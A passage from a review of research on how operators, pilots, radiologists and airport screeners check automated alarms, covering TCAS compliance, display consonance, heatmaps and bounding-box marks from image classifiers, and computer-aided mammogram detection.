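The main limit of the chemical plant experiments is that the raw data always showed correctly whether a container was faulty. Evidence sensitivity was therefore 100%, and a participant who overrode an alarm after seeing a clean image could not be wrong. The same is true of the photographs in the drone experiment. These studies show when people will look at the data, but they do not test what happens when an alarm is correct but the data do not show the fault. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much a check must reduce uncertainty to have the effects they found.

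Suppose the heat image showed only 60% of the faulty containers, and people checked every alarm and overrode it whenever the image showed no fault. At a PPV of 0.3, 30 out of 100 alarms would be correct, and the image would show 18 of those faults. People would make the right decision on 88 alarms, compared with 70 if they ignored them all, but they would still override 12 of the 30 correct alarms.

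At a PPV of 0.9, the same habit would make people right about 64 of 100 alarms, compared with 90 if they followed every alarm without looking. The image would show 54 of the 90 faults, so people would act on those and correctly override the 10 false alarms, but they would also override 36 correct ones. If penalties are equal and the image shows 60% of faults and never makes a sound container look faulty, obeying the image is worse than following the alarm whenever the PPV is above 0.71. An incomplete check becomes more dangerous as the PPV rises, because more of the clean images come from faulty containers.

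An operator who knew the image's limits would do better to act on an alarm with a PPV of 0.9, even after seeing a clean image. But an operator trained on images that are always right has no reason to learn those limits.

### When the check is ambiguous or misleading

Few experiments have used a check that could leave the operator uncertain or wrong. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search blurred pictures of nine digits for the digit 3. Each picture appeared for one second, along with an automated system's indication of whether it contained a 3. The student could then answer or give up two points to see the same picture for another three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a mistake by more than ten percentage points,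 which was hard for a student to know.

Half the students believed they were screening for cancer and saw red and green signals. The other half sorted two types of tissue and saw dark and light blue signals. Both groups had the same pictures and payoffs. Students took more second looks in the cancer version, though the difference came from those whose system gave many false alarms (a PPV of 0.6). These students took the most second looks of any group in the cancer version and the fewest in the tissue version. This supports the idea that the imagined consequences of an error affect checking even when the payoffs don't change.

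Students also looked again more often when the system reported no target than when it reported one, even when both kinds of report were correct 80% of the time. Wiczorek and Meyer interpret this as a particular unwillingness to miss something. They analysed only how often students looked again, not whether this made their answers more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that people will give something up for a check that may not settle the question, but not whether they give the result too much weight.

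*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) came closer to testing a correct alarm with misleading evidence. Sixty students controlled water levels, flows and temperatures in a simplified plant while responding to alarms for two faults, a break in a steam line and a ruptured tube in a steam generator. If a student acknowledged an alarm, indicators for that fault appeared, and the student had to decide whether the fault was real. The key indicator was normally red for a fault and green for no fault.

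When a steam line break and a tube rupture occurred together, the indicators for the tube became misleading, so a real rupture could look like normal operation. Both faults occurred in 10 of every 40 cycles, and the tube ruptured without a steam line break in another 10, so the indicators were unreliable for half of all real ruptures.

Some students had ordinary alarms, half of which were correct. Others had likelihood alarms, with an "Alarm" level that was correct 90% of the time and a "Warning" level that was correct 10% of the time. Ragsdale and colleagues measured how well students told real faults from false alarms on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the steam line break, whose indicators were always accurate, students scored 0.92 with ordinary alarms and 0.97 with likelihood alarms. For the ruptured tube, they scored 0.66 and 0.76. The tube scores include the cycles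 in which its indicators were accurate, so students probably did worse on the masked ruptures alone.

Likelihood alarms helped most when the steam line had broken and the tube's indicators could mislead. This makes sense, because an alarm that is correct 90% of the time gives a student much more reason to distrust a green indicator than one that is correct half the time. But students who had a likelihood alarm for the steam line and an ordinary alarm for the tube tended not to look at the steam line's indicators. They then did not know whether the line had broken, so they could not tell whether to believe the tube's indicators.

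The students were novices using a simple simulator, in which faults were far more common than in a real power station. Professional operators would probably know which faults can mask others, but they would also have many more indicators to consider.

Professional airport screeners can check the X-ray image themselves, but it is often ambiguous. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested 100 screeners on images of laptops and other electrical devices, some of which had bombs, guns or knives built into them. One group saw the devices in trays without automated help. A second group saw them in trays with a system that framed possible explosives, and a third had the same system but saw the devices inside packed bags. The system caught 75% of the bombs and falsely flagged 9% of the other images. Explosives appeared in 4.2%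 of images, so the system's PPV, the share of its alarms that were correct, was about 0.27.

The system helped screeners find more bombs in trays, but in packed bags they ignored many of its alarms and missed many bombs. As with the bare explosives and complete bombs in the earlier screener study, the detector was equally accurate in both conditions, but screeners could see more in one than in the other. No group searched packed bags unaided, so the experiment cannot show exactly how many overrides the clutter caused. Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the system failed to flag, which Huegli and colleagues attribute to relying too much on the absence of an alarm.

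They recommend that staff always examine a flagged bag further, by opening it or testing it for traces of explosives, instead of letting the screener clear it from the image. This replaces an ambiguous check with a better one, but it takes staff time. According to CASRA, checkpoints can probably do this for about 5% of bags without extra staff, and a system with a 9% false-alarm rate would flag more than that. Manzey and colleagues give similar advice for alarms that operators cannot check at all. They argue that where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, operators should have binding orders to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots usually do for warnings from their collision-avoidance system.

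## Displays that agree or disagree with the alarm's rule

Airline pilots must usually obey TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and commands the pilot to climb or descend if it predicts a collision. But in a 1993 survey by Ciemier and colleagues, pilots reported deliberately not following 24.7% of these commands. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, cite this figure and a 1991 survey in which pilots admitted responding late to ground-proximity warnings and pulling up less sharply than the procedure required. In both surveys, false alarms were the main reason for hesitating.

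Pritchett and Hansman suspected that cockpit displays also contributed. A display is dissonant if it leads a pilot to judge danger by a different rule from the alarm's, and consonant if it shows the basis for the alarm. On the factory line, a photograph of a part's surface is dissonant with an ultrasonic detector because it leads the operator to look for surface marks. A plot of the echo with the trigger level marked on it would be consonant.

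### Clearer displays and lower compliance

Pritchett and Hansman had 18 airline pilots fly simulated landings while another aircraft approached a parallel runway and strayed towards them. A modified version of TCAS gave commands on most approaches. Pilots counted as conforming if they reacted within five seconds and climbed or descended at least as sharply as the command required. They did not conform in about 40% of the approaches with commands. Even pilots who reacted within five seconds matched the command only 61% of the time, so slow reactions were only part of the reason. Pilots who did not conform turned more often, perhaps because they thought a turn made the climb or descent unnecessary.

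Near misses, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, were more common when pilots did not conform. But the statistically significant difference was between pilots who followed a command they saw and pilots who saw no command and chose a different manoeuvre. Some of that benefit probably came from having an alarm at all, because pilots who saw a command were significantly better at staying 1,000 feet apart, even when they did not follow it exactly.

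The pilots also tried different traffic displays. One added the other aircraft's normal approach path to the map, and another drew the traffic on the main flight instrument. Pilots rated the two additions together 11 times as highly as the standard map for giving a clear picture. However, they conformed to the alarm less often and had more near misses when using the new displays.

Seventeen of the 18 pilots liked the approach-path marking, and some said it freed them from monitoring how fast the other aircraft was closing. But TCAS estimates the time to a collision by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft three nautical miles apart have 90 seconds if they are closing at 120 knots, but only 22.5 seconds at 480 knots. A pilot who watches only the other aircraft's position could miss that difference.

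One benefit of the new map was that pilots using it made fewer avoidance manoeuvres before any alarm sounded, which suggests that they felt less threatened by an aircraft flying normally.

### Two alarm rules

Pritchett and Hansman (1997) tested 19 people, 11 of whom had never flown an aircraft, to find out what rule people use without an alarm. Their conference paper, which has the same title, reports that participants reacted when the other aircraft was an average of 1,346 feet to the side, whether it was closing quickly or slowly. The time left before the aircraft were closest therefore varied widely, and some participants reacted after that point had passed. Participants did not take closing speed into account even when displays added the other aircraft's heading and predicted path. When the other aircraft was closing quickly, 42% of reactions came too late for any of six possible manoeuvres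 to work.

The next experiment compared two alarm rules on approach paths 2,000 feet apart. The distance rule set off an alarm when the other aircraft came within 1,350 feet to the side, almost exactly the distance at which people reacted on their own. Air traffic controllers use a similar rule when they monitor a "non-transgression zone" between runways.

The probability rule, developed at MIT by Carpenter and Kuchar, set off an alarm when the chance of a collision reached 1 in 1,000 even if the pilot responded with a climbing turn. The positions that triggered the alarm depended on the other aircraft's speed, heading and angle of bank.

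The table shows how long before a collision each alarm sounded, and when people with a plain map reacted. The reaction times are averages across runs with and without alarms.

| Other aircraft's path | Distance rule | Probability rule | People with a plain map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow drift into a collision** | 22 seconds | 17 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| **Fast crossing into a collision** | 9 seconds | 12 seconds | About 8 seconds |

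In two other scenarios, the aircraft would have passed at least 500 feet apart without any action, so the distance rule's alarms, which always sounded, were false. The probability rule gave a false alarm in 46% of the slow passes and in nearly all the fast ones, where the aircraft passed little more than 500 feet apart. Since the four scenarios were equally common, the PPV was 50% for the distance rule and about 58% for the probability rule. The probability rule's main advantage was the three extra seconds it gave before a fast collision.

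### The 12-person experiment

Twelve people used three maps. One was plain, one showed the distance rule's boundary, and one showed the probability rule's boundary, which changed shape every second. Each map appeared with no alarm, with the distance alarm and with the probability alarm. Each person completed 36 runs, with four scenarios for each combination of map and alarm condition. Their main task was to keep the wings level in turbulence, and they also pressed a button to show whether they thought an avoidance manoeuvre was necessary. Pritchett and Hansman told them to use their best judgement and did not require them to obey the alarm.

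The map with the distance boundary could contradict a correct alarm. In the fast crossing, the probability alarm sounded when the other aircraft was still 1,780 feet to the side, outside the 1,350-foot boundary. For about three seconds, the alarm would sound while the map appeared to show the aircraft at a safe distance.

Pritchett and Hansman measured the time between each person's reaction and the moment when each rule was met. When there was no alarm, people reacted closer to the moment a rule was met if the map showed that rule's boundary than if the map was plain. The difference was statistically significant for both the distance rule and the probability rule.

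The evidence was weaker when alarms sounded. As the idea of consonance predicts, people responded soonest to the probability alarm when the map showed its own boundary and latest when it showed the distance boundary, but reactions varied so much that the differences were not significant. People also tended to rate the probability alarm as too early and to respond to it more slowly than to the distance alarm, but these were only trends.

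One significant result does not fit the idea of consonance. People reacted closer to the distance alarm when the map showed either boundary than when it showed neither, so even a boundary that contradicted the alarm helped. Any line on the map may have made people more alert to the other aircraft's position.

The effects on safety were small. When the map showed the probability boundary, people correctly detected somewhat more collisions than with the plain map, but this was only a trend. In the fast crossing, they also made fewer late decisions with the probability boundary, but the difference was significant only when the alarm followed the distance rule. Late and missed detections remained common with every map.

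### The 45-person experiment

Pritchett's *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* reports a larger experiment with clearer results. The experiment used the same two alarm rules and three kinds of map, but 15 scenarios instead of four. Each of the 45 participants completed 45 runs using only one kind of map, so that what they learned from one would not affect how they used another.

On average, people reacted about five seconds after an alarm. The probability alarm made them react sooner than they otherwise would have, but the distance alarm did not bring their reactions closer to the distance rule. Showing the distance boundary had few significant effects, as Pritchett had expected, since people already judged danger in much the same way without it.

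Reactions were closest to the probability rule when both the alarm and the map used it. They were furthest from it, and people were slowest to accept the better alarm, when the probability alarm sounded but the map showed the familiar distance boundary. Pritchett concluded that displays should not show familiar information that can contradict a more accurate but less intuitive alarm.

Pritchett acknowledges another possible explanation, that the probability boundary simply prompted people to react earlier, without helping them judge which aircraft were dangerous. People usually reacted after both rules had been met, so anything that made them react earlier would also bring their reactions closer to the times when the rules were met. Earlier reactions were safer in these scenarios, but a person who reacts earlier to every aircraft will also break off more landings unnecessarily.

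The smaller experiment offers weak evidence against this explanation. In the slow drift, people reacted about 21 seconds before the collision with the plain map and 20 seconds before it with the probability boundary, which is closer to the rule's 17 seconds. The difference is one second among 12 people, but only a real change of rule would explain why they waited longer with the boundary.

It is also uncertain how much harm the contradictory boundary did. Pritchett compared maps that agreed with the alarm to maps that contradicted it, so a difference could mean that the distance boundary slowed people down, that the probability boundary helped them, or both. In the 12-person experiment, people responded later to the probability alarm with the distance boundary than with a plain map, but the difference was not significant.

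Later publications support the main finding but add little independent evidence. In *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts* (2001), Pritchett and Vandor report that whether a display agreed with the alarm's rule significantly affected both how well people detected collisions and how much they agreed with alarms. Pritchett had earlier named a forthcoming thesis by Vandor as the full account of the 45-person experiment, so the 2001 paper may describe the same data. *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (2003) reanalyses an earlier collision-detection study with a method that compares the information people use with the information an alarm uses. The main effects were the same as in the original analysis.

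### Why pilots check an alarm and then disagree

Pritchett and Hansman divide an override into two steps. The pilot first decides that the alarm needs confirming and then reaches a different conclusion. They suggest three reasons for the first step.

One reason pilots may override a collision alarm is that they worry it will sound too late or unnecessarily. Because collisions are rare, a pilot hardly ever sees the alarm prove correct and has little chance to build trust in it. Pilots may also believe they have information the system lacks, such as another pilot's intentions heard over the radio, or they may trust their own judgement more than the alarm.

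This last reason could explain why the airline pilots conformed most with the display that gave them the least information. A detailed map can make pilots more confident without making them more accurate, especially if it leaves out information the alarm uses.

The second step depends on the rule the pilot uses to check the alarm. A pilot who judges by distance will think that an alarm about a distant but fast-closing aircraft is too early. If the display shows distance clearly and closing speed poorly, looking at it again will not correct the mistake. The pilot may also remember the alarm as false and trust the next one less.

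Checking delays the pilot's response even when the pilot ends up agreeing with the command. The non-conformance rate includes these delays only when they exceed the five-second limit, so it understates how often pilots treat a command as advice.

### What pilots do in service

These experiments may not predict how airline crews behave. None of the 12 participants was an airline pilot, although six had some flying experience and another three were flight instructors. Pilots and non-pilots performed similarly in the experiment without alarms, so inexperience may matter less than it seems. The participants' freedom to use their own judgement is a bigger difference, because an airline pilot who ignores a TCAS command usually breaks a rule.

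Surveys show that what pilots can see still affects whether they follow an alarm's commands in real flights. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, surveyed 3,800 pilots for *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). Of the 1,321 who said how many commands they had received in the previous five years, 194 (14.7%) reported at least one that the crew did not follow precisely or could not follow. EUROCONTROL estimates that crews did not follow about 11% of all commands.

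Among 131 pilots who gave a reason, 59 said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by sight, and only six said they did not trust the system. The view from the window also serves as a display, and it can mislead. EUROCONTROL warns that a pilot has little chance of knowing whether the aircraft in sight is the one that triggered the command. The cockpit map may not help the pilot identify it, because at a common scale setting the positions shown can be wrong by about a nautical mile in distance and 10 degrees in direction.

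A command can seem to contradict the visible situation. In one incident in the EUROCONTROL report, a crew ignored a command to descend because another aircraft was climbing below them and they believed descending towards it would increase the risk. Such a command can be right if the other aircraft will climb through their altitude before they meet, but the two aircraft's current positions do not show that.

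Radar recordings suggest that compliance is much lower than pilots report. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds. A summary of this work, *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski), classifies only 38% of commands as followed. This figure is low partly because the test was strict. A pilot in level flight who took five seconds to react and then manoeuvred at the standard rate would need 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a check at eight seconds would count a normal response as a failure. After 12 seconds, however, pilots were still flying almost a third of commands incorrectly.

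Some of the gap between the survey and the radar data probably comes from slow or weak responses that pilots remember as compliance. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons for non-compliance, so their figures cannot show how much of it was due to displays.

A more direct test gives little support for changing the display. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs and were complying, on average, for 96.6% of a command's duration. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, while a training programme was effective. This result refutes the earlier experiments only if the changes included drawing the alarm's rule. But it suggests that modifying the traffic display will not necessarily improve compliance, and that pilots can learn about an alarm in training instead of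 working it out from a display within seconds.

### Complex rules and false alarms

Some alarm rules are too complex to show. The probability boundary changed shape every second, and Pritchett and Hansman thought it might be too distracting for a display that pilots rely on during landing. It was also a simplified version of the full calculation. An alarm that combines dozens of measurements may have no boundary that a designer could draw on a map. A simpler boundary would sometimes contradict the alarm and so bring back the dissonance it was meant to remove.

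Even a fully consonant display can be a poor check on the alarm. If a map shows the alarm's own boundary and uses the same data, the other aircraft will be inside the boundary every time the alarm sounds, whether or not a collision is coming. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not make the pilot more confident in the alarm. In the 12-person experiment, half of all alarms were false, and with the distance rule the map would have appeared to confirm every false one.

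Operators can still use a display that agrees with the alarm's rule to detect when the alarm has sounded without the rule being met. Participants in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues rejected most false alarms this way because their gauge showed the permitted range. They could not have done so if the range itself had been wrong.

Closer agreement with an alarm is not always an improvement. In the 45-person experiment, people agreed most closely with the distance alarm when the map showed the distance boundary, even though it was the worse alarm, because it matched what they already believed. They agreed much less closely with the probability alarm when the map showed the probability boundary.

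## Boxes and heatmaps that mark the fault or miss it

Image-analysis software raises alarms using a calculation with millions of learned numbers, which designers cannot draw as a line on a map. They usually give the operator a location mark instead, such as a box or a heatmap, and the operator looks there before deciding whether to believe the alarm.

The mark narrows what the operator checks. Suppose a camera system correctly flags a metal part as cracked but marks a harmless scratch at the other end. The operator examines the scratch, finds nothing wrong and clears the part, even though the crack is visible in the photograph. A correctly placed mark can also fail if the operator looks there and sees nothing unusual.

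### How systems produce marks

Boxes usually come from an object detector, which is trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around the things it should find. Given a new image, the detector generates many possible boxes, scores each one and keeps those above a threshold. The remaining boxes are the alarm, so every alarm from such a detector marks a place in the image.

The system can still draw its box in the wrong place. Engineers measure placement by "intersection over union", which is the area shared by the system's box and a human-drawn box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If two boxes of equal size overlap by half, the result is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. Under a common test, a mark is correct only if the result is above 0.5.

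An image classifier gives the whole image a single label, such as "cracked", without showing where the fault is. A heatmap is usually made afterward by a separate calculation that estimates which parts of the image contributed most to that label.

One widely used method, Grad-CAM, works from the last layer of image features inside the classifier. In ResNet, a common family of classifiers, this layer divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell, the layer holds hundreds of numbers, which measure how strongly different learned patterns appear there. Grad-CAM calculates how much the label's score would rise if each pattern were stronger, and uses the answers as weights:

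heat in a cell = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

Here a is the strength of a pattern in that cell and w is the pattern's weight. Software then stretches the 49 values smoothly over the photograph. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the heatmap cannot show exactly where a hairline crack runs.

Another method, extremal perturbation, searches for a small part of the image, such as 5% of its pixels, that keeps the classifier's confidence in the label as high as possible.

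A classifier can label a part correctly but produce a misplaced heatmap, because it may have used something other than the fault. If most of the cracked parts in its training photographs were lying in a red reject tray, the classifier may learn to recognise the tray. It will then label many cracked parts correctly, but the heatmap will highlight the tray. The heatmap correctly shows what the classifier used, but it doesn't help an operator find the crack. Some heatmap calculations are also unstable, so tiny changes to an image can radically change the heatmap.

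Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* that heatmaps often highlighted the main object in a photograph whether the label was right or wrong. If a sensible-looking heatmap is equally common with right and wrong labels, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not make anyone more confident in the label.

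### When the mark is in the wrong place

Nguyen and colleagues tested how heatmaps affect people's decisions. They showed 320 members of the public photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, and the rest judged photographs of dogs labelled by breed. After five practice questions with feedback, each person answered 30 test questions without it. The researchers had altered a third of the test photographs to fool the classifier, and the classifier had labelled half of the unaltered ones wrongly.

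Each person saw only one kind of evidence. Some saw no heatmap, and others saw one made by Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation. A further group saw a map from a salient-object detector, a separate program that highlights whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. This group got the same instructions as those with real heatmaps, so they could not know that the map did not explain the label. The last group saw three similar photographs from the classifier's training set.

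The table shows the results for unaltered photographs of dogs.

| Evidence shown with the label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **No heatmap** | 75% | 42% |
| **Grad-CAM** | 78% | 39% |
| **Extremal perturbation** | 79% | 32% |
| **Salient-object map** | 71% | 46% |
| **Three similar photographs** | 80% | 33% |

People with the salient-object map rejected 37% of all labels, compared with 33% for people with no map. Nguyen and colleagues looked at examples and found that these maps covered the dog's whole body or even irrelevant areas, which they think made people doubt the labels. The doubt made people more accurate when the label was wrong and less accurate when it was right, but it did not help them tell the two apart. Based on the figures in the table, sensitivity (d′) was 0.46 with the map and 0.47 without it.

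This kind of doubt is useful only if the system is wrong often enough. On these figures, the salient-object map would increase the number of correct decisions only if fewer than about 53% of the labels were right. The classifier was right about 77% of the time on the full collection of dog photographs, so the extra rejections would cause more errors there than they prevented. The same reasoning applies to alarms, with the PPV in place of the share of right labels. If rejecting a true alarm and accepting a false one are equally serious, an operator who distrusts every alarm with an odd-looking mark will make better decisions overall when the PPV is low, but worse ones when it is high.

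The evidence that misplaced maps caused the extra rejections is weak. Each figure for these two groups comes from only about 320 to 350 judgements, so a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. With ImageNet photographs, people rejected 38.0% of labels with the salient-object map and 37.7% without it. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare people's answers for well-placed and misplaced maps, and they chose their examples after seeing the results.

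The experiment gives stronger evidence of the opposite danger, that a mark in a sensible place can make a wrong answer convincing. People shown extremal perturbation maps rejected only 32% of the wrong dog labels, ten percentage points fewer than people shown no map. They were also less accurate across all the dog photographs, including the altered ones (57% compared with 62%, a statistically significant difference). Both extremal perturbation and Grad-CAM often highlighted the dog's face, where a person might look to identify the breed. On the factory line, a neat box around a scratch could make a false alarm convincing in the same way.

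Heatmaps were more useful with everyday objects. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the ImageNet results to match the natural mix of easy and hard photographs. Using only the best confidence cutoff to accept or reject the classifier's labels would have been right 81% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence were right 85% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 89%. Much of the gain came from correct labels that the classifier gave with high confidence. People accepted 98% of these with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 92% with no heatmap.

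But heatmaps could also fail to support a correct label. People shown a heatmap rejected the classifier's correct label of "car wheel" for one photograph. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to poor highlighting or low confidence. People shown three similar photographs accepted the label, probably because one of the three showed a car with the same label.

People can make the correct decision even when a heatmap is badly placed. For correctly labelled photographs, Nguyen and colleagues compared how well each heatmap covered the object with how often people made the correct decision. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the correlations for dogs were close to zero. People often accepted a correct label even when the heatmap barely touched the object. They could usually find a car or a bird without help, so this result may not apply to a small crack or tumour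 that an operator would miss without the mark.

An operator who sees a misplaced mark needs to know how often correct alarms have one. Suppose the mark covers no visible defect in 30% of correct alarms and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so if half of all alarms are correct, a misplaced mark lowers the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.33. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless inspection, the operator should still inspect the whole part, not only the marked area.

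### Marks that match parts of two images

Some systems mark the parts of an image that they used to decide. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built two classifiers that compare a new photograph with training photographs, patch by patch. They wanted to avoid errors that come from comparing whole images. One classifier that did so labelled an ibex as a parachute because the picture had the same cloudy blue sky as many photographs of parachutes.

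The new classifiers first find the 50 training photographs most similar to the one being classified. They divide each photograph into 49 patches and look for patches that match. They then rank the 50 photographs again using the five best-matching pairs of patches, and answer with the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five training photographs with boxes around the matching patches, such as those showing the beak or wing of two birds.

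In a test with 355 people and photographs of 200 bird species, half the labels were wrong. The table shows how often people decided correctly with the better of the two new classifiers, an ordinary classifier, and one that showed similar photographs without boxes.

| Evidence shown with the label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90% | 41% |
| **Similar photographs with matching patches marked** | 86% | 53% |
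| **Similar photographs from whole-image matching** | Not compared here | 33% |

The marked patches made people reject more labels, as the salient-object map had, but this time people also became slightly better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 66% for people shown no evidence, and sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.05 to 1.17. Photographs from whole-image matching had the opposite effect and made wrong labels more convincing. In one example, a classifier labelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw similar photographs without boxes accepted the label, and all three who saw marked patches rejected it.

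Each group worked with a different classifier and different images, which could explain some of these differences. Two more groups provide a comparison without that problem, because they saw the same training photographs as the users of the new classifiers but with the boxes hidden. They were 66% and 64% accurate, compared with 70% and 68% for people who saw the boxes. Both differences were statistically significant, so the boxes themselves helped people identify birds. The boxes made no significant difference with ImageNet photographs, where people already knew most of the objects.

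The benefit of the marked patches depends on how often the system is wrong. With the better classifier, people who saw the patches rejected 12 more of every 100 wrong labels than people with no evidence did, but they also rejected four more of every 100 right ones. The patches therefore reduce total errors only if fewer than about 76% of labels are right. The classifier's actual accuracy on birds was 83%, so in normal use people might have made slightly more errors with the patches than without evidence. The patches could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label were much worse than rejecting a right one.

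Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra rejections. Some boxes marked background or other uninformative patches, which may have made people doubt the label. Also, when most people rejected a correct label, the feature that distinguishes the species, such as a field sparrow's belly stripes, was often hidden in the photograph.

### When the mark is right but the person sees nothing

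Radiologists had the same problem with early computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues collected 300 film mammogram exams for *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), including 66 in which radiologists had missed a cancer in normal practice. Eight radiologists read all 300 with and without the software. On average, they ignored 71% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed without it.

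Health Imaging's *AJR*, a trade report on the study, gives the numbers behind this percentage. With the software's help, the average radiologist found 3.75 more cancerous lesions but ignored correct marks on another 9.25. Sensitivity rose from 55% to 61%, and the average number of women recalled for more tests rose from 76 to 86. Nishikawa and colleagues also measured performance with a score that combines correct detections and false alarms. It rose only from 0.641 to 0.659, which was not quite statistically significant.

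At least one of two radiologists could see each of these cancers when looking back at the images. But someone who already knows that a patient has cancer has a strong reason to take a faint shadow seriously, while a radiologist with a computer mark has to decide whether the shadow differs from all the harmless ones. A mark helps a radiologist who never looked at the right spot, but it is much less useful to one who looked there and thought the tissue was normal, because it doesn't show what is wrong with the tissue.

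The radiologists also had good reason to dismiss most marks. The software made an average of 0.6 false marks per image, or about 720 in total if each examination had the usual four images. It marked 13 lesions that the average radiologist had missed. Excluding marks on cancers that the radiologists found themselves, fewer than 2% of the marks were useful. Following every mark would make sense only if missing a cancer were at least 55 times worse than recalling a woman needlessly.

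Measured this way, the radiologists were fairly good at judging marks. They acted on about 29% of the marks on cancers they had missed. Since they recalled only about ten more women each, they must have dismissed nearly all the false marks. The main problem was that most of the missed cancers looked too much like normal tissue for them to tell the difference.

Useful marks are even rarer in normal screening. Nishikawa, interviewed by Yeager for *In CAD We Trust?*, estimated that about four in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that a radiologist may miss one of them. At two false marks per examination, the software would make about 2,000 false marks for every cancer it could help the radiologist find. Yeager also describes a 2011 study of 1.6 million film mammograms from nearly 685,000 women, in which the software increased false alarms without improving the detection of invasive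 cancer.

Nishikawa pointed out another reason for distrust. Designers train the software to mark cancers, so it leaves many suspicious-looking but harmless areas unmarked. Even though the software is right not to mark these areas, a radiologist who notices one may conclude that it misses cancers and take its marks less seriously.

Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct marks and benefited more from the software, according to Health Imaging. They may have been less confident in their own view that the tissue was normal. But they were not necessarily better at judging the marks, because a radiologist who accepts more marks, both correct and false, will also ignore fewer correct ones.

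This software is now old, and it works differently from the AI systems in the 2025 and 2026 mammogram studies described earlier. But those studies similarly found that radiologists could not always see what the AI had correctly marked.

### Frames around explosives

Hügli and colleagues tested 122 airport screeners, each using one of three simulated detectors that caught 86%, 60% or 21% of explosives. The choice of detector hardly affected how many complete bombs the screeners found, which according to CASRA was between 79% and 88% with all three. They could recognise a bomb without a frame around it, and their confidence was high.

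Screeners needed the frames for bare explosives, and the two better detectors helped them considerably. They still found fewer than either of those detectors would have found alone. The frame showed them where to look, but a bare explosive still looked harmless, and they dismissed about half of the best detector's correct alarms.

A mark can help most with faults that people cannot recognise on their own, but those are also the faults they are most likely to dismiss after looking. Screeners already knew where to look, so they needed a better reason to believe the alarm or a different test, not a brighter or more precise frame.

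In an earlier experiment with scanners that showed each bag from only one angle, screeners also dismissed many correct alarms on bare explosives. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* that airports consider letting the detector decide which bags need a further search, instead of asking screeners to clear alarms on screen. CASRA reports that most countries already do this. Screeners still have to examine the images, because they can recognise some bombs that the detector misses.

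The drawback is the number of bags that staff must search. CASRA expects newer computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image, to bring false alarms below 5% of bags. But even a detector that caught 90% of explosives and falsely flagged 5% of other bags would have a PPV of only about 15 to 27% at the rates of real and simulated explosives that screeners normally see. Most frames would still surround harmless items, so screeners who cleared alarms on screen would have reason to doubt them.

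### Comparing marks with no marks

These studies do not show what would have happened if the same alarms had come without a mark. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, came closer to testing this. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no help in the first session. In the other three, they saw a "Normal" or "Abnormal" label on each X-ray that they believed came from an AI system.

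The researchers chose the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong. In the last session, each X-ray labelled "Abnormal" also had a box around the suspicious area. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the experiment's purpose. The table shows how often the other five erred when the label was wrong.

| Wrong label | No AI | Label without a box | Label, with boxes on "Abnormal" X-rays |
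|---|---|---|---|
| **"Normal" for a patient with cancer** | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| **"Abnormal" for a patient without cancer** | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels caused many errors with or without boxes. With boxes, radiologists missed significantly fewer of the cancers wrongly labelled "Normal", and they recommended a scan more often when the label was correctly "Abnormal". The boxes did not make them more likely to act on false alarms; needless scans fell slightly, but not significantly.

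The fall in missed cancers is hard to interpret, because X-rays labelled "Normal" had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But only four X-rays with cancer were labelled "Normal", and five radiologists read them, which makes 20 judgements in each session, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three judgements. Radiologists also saw the boxes only in the last session, after they had seen the same X-rays three times, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

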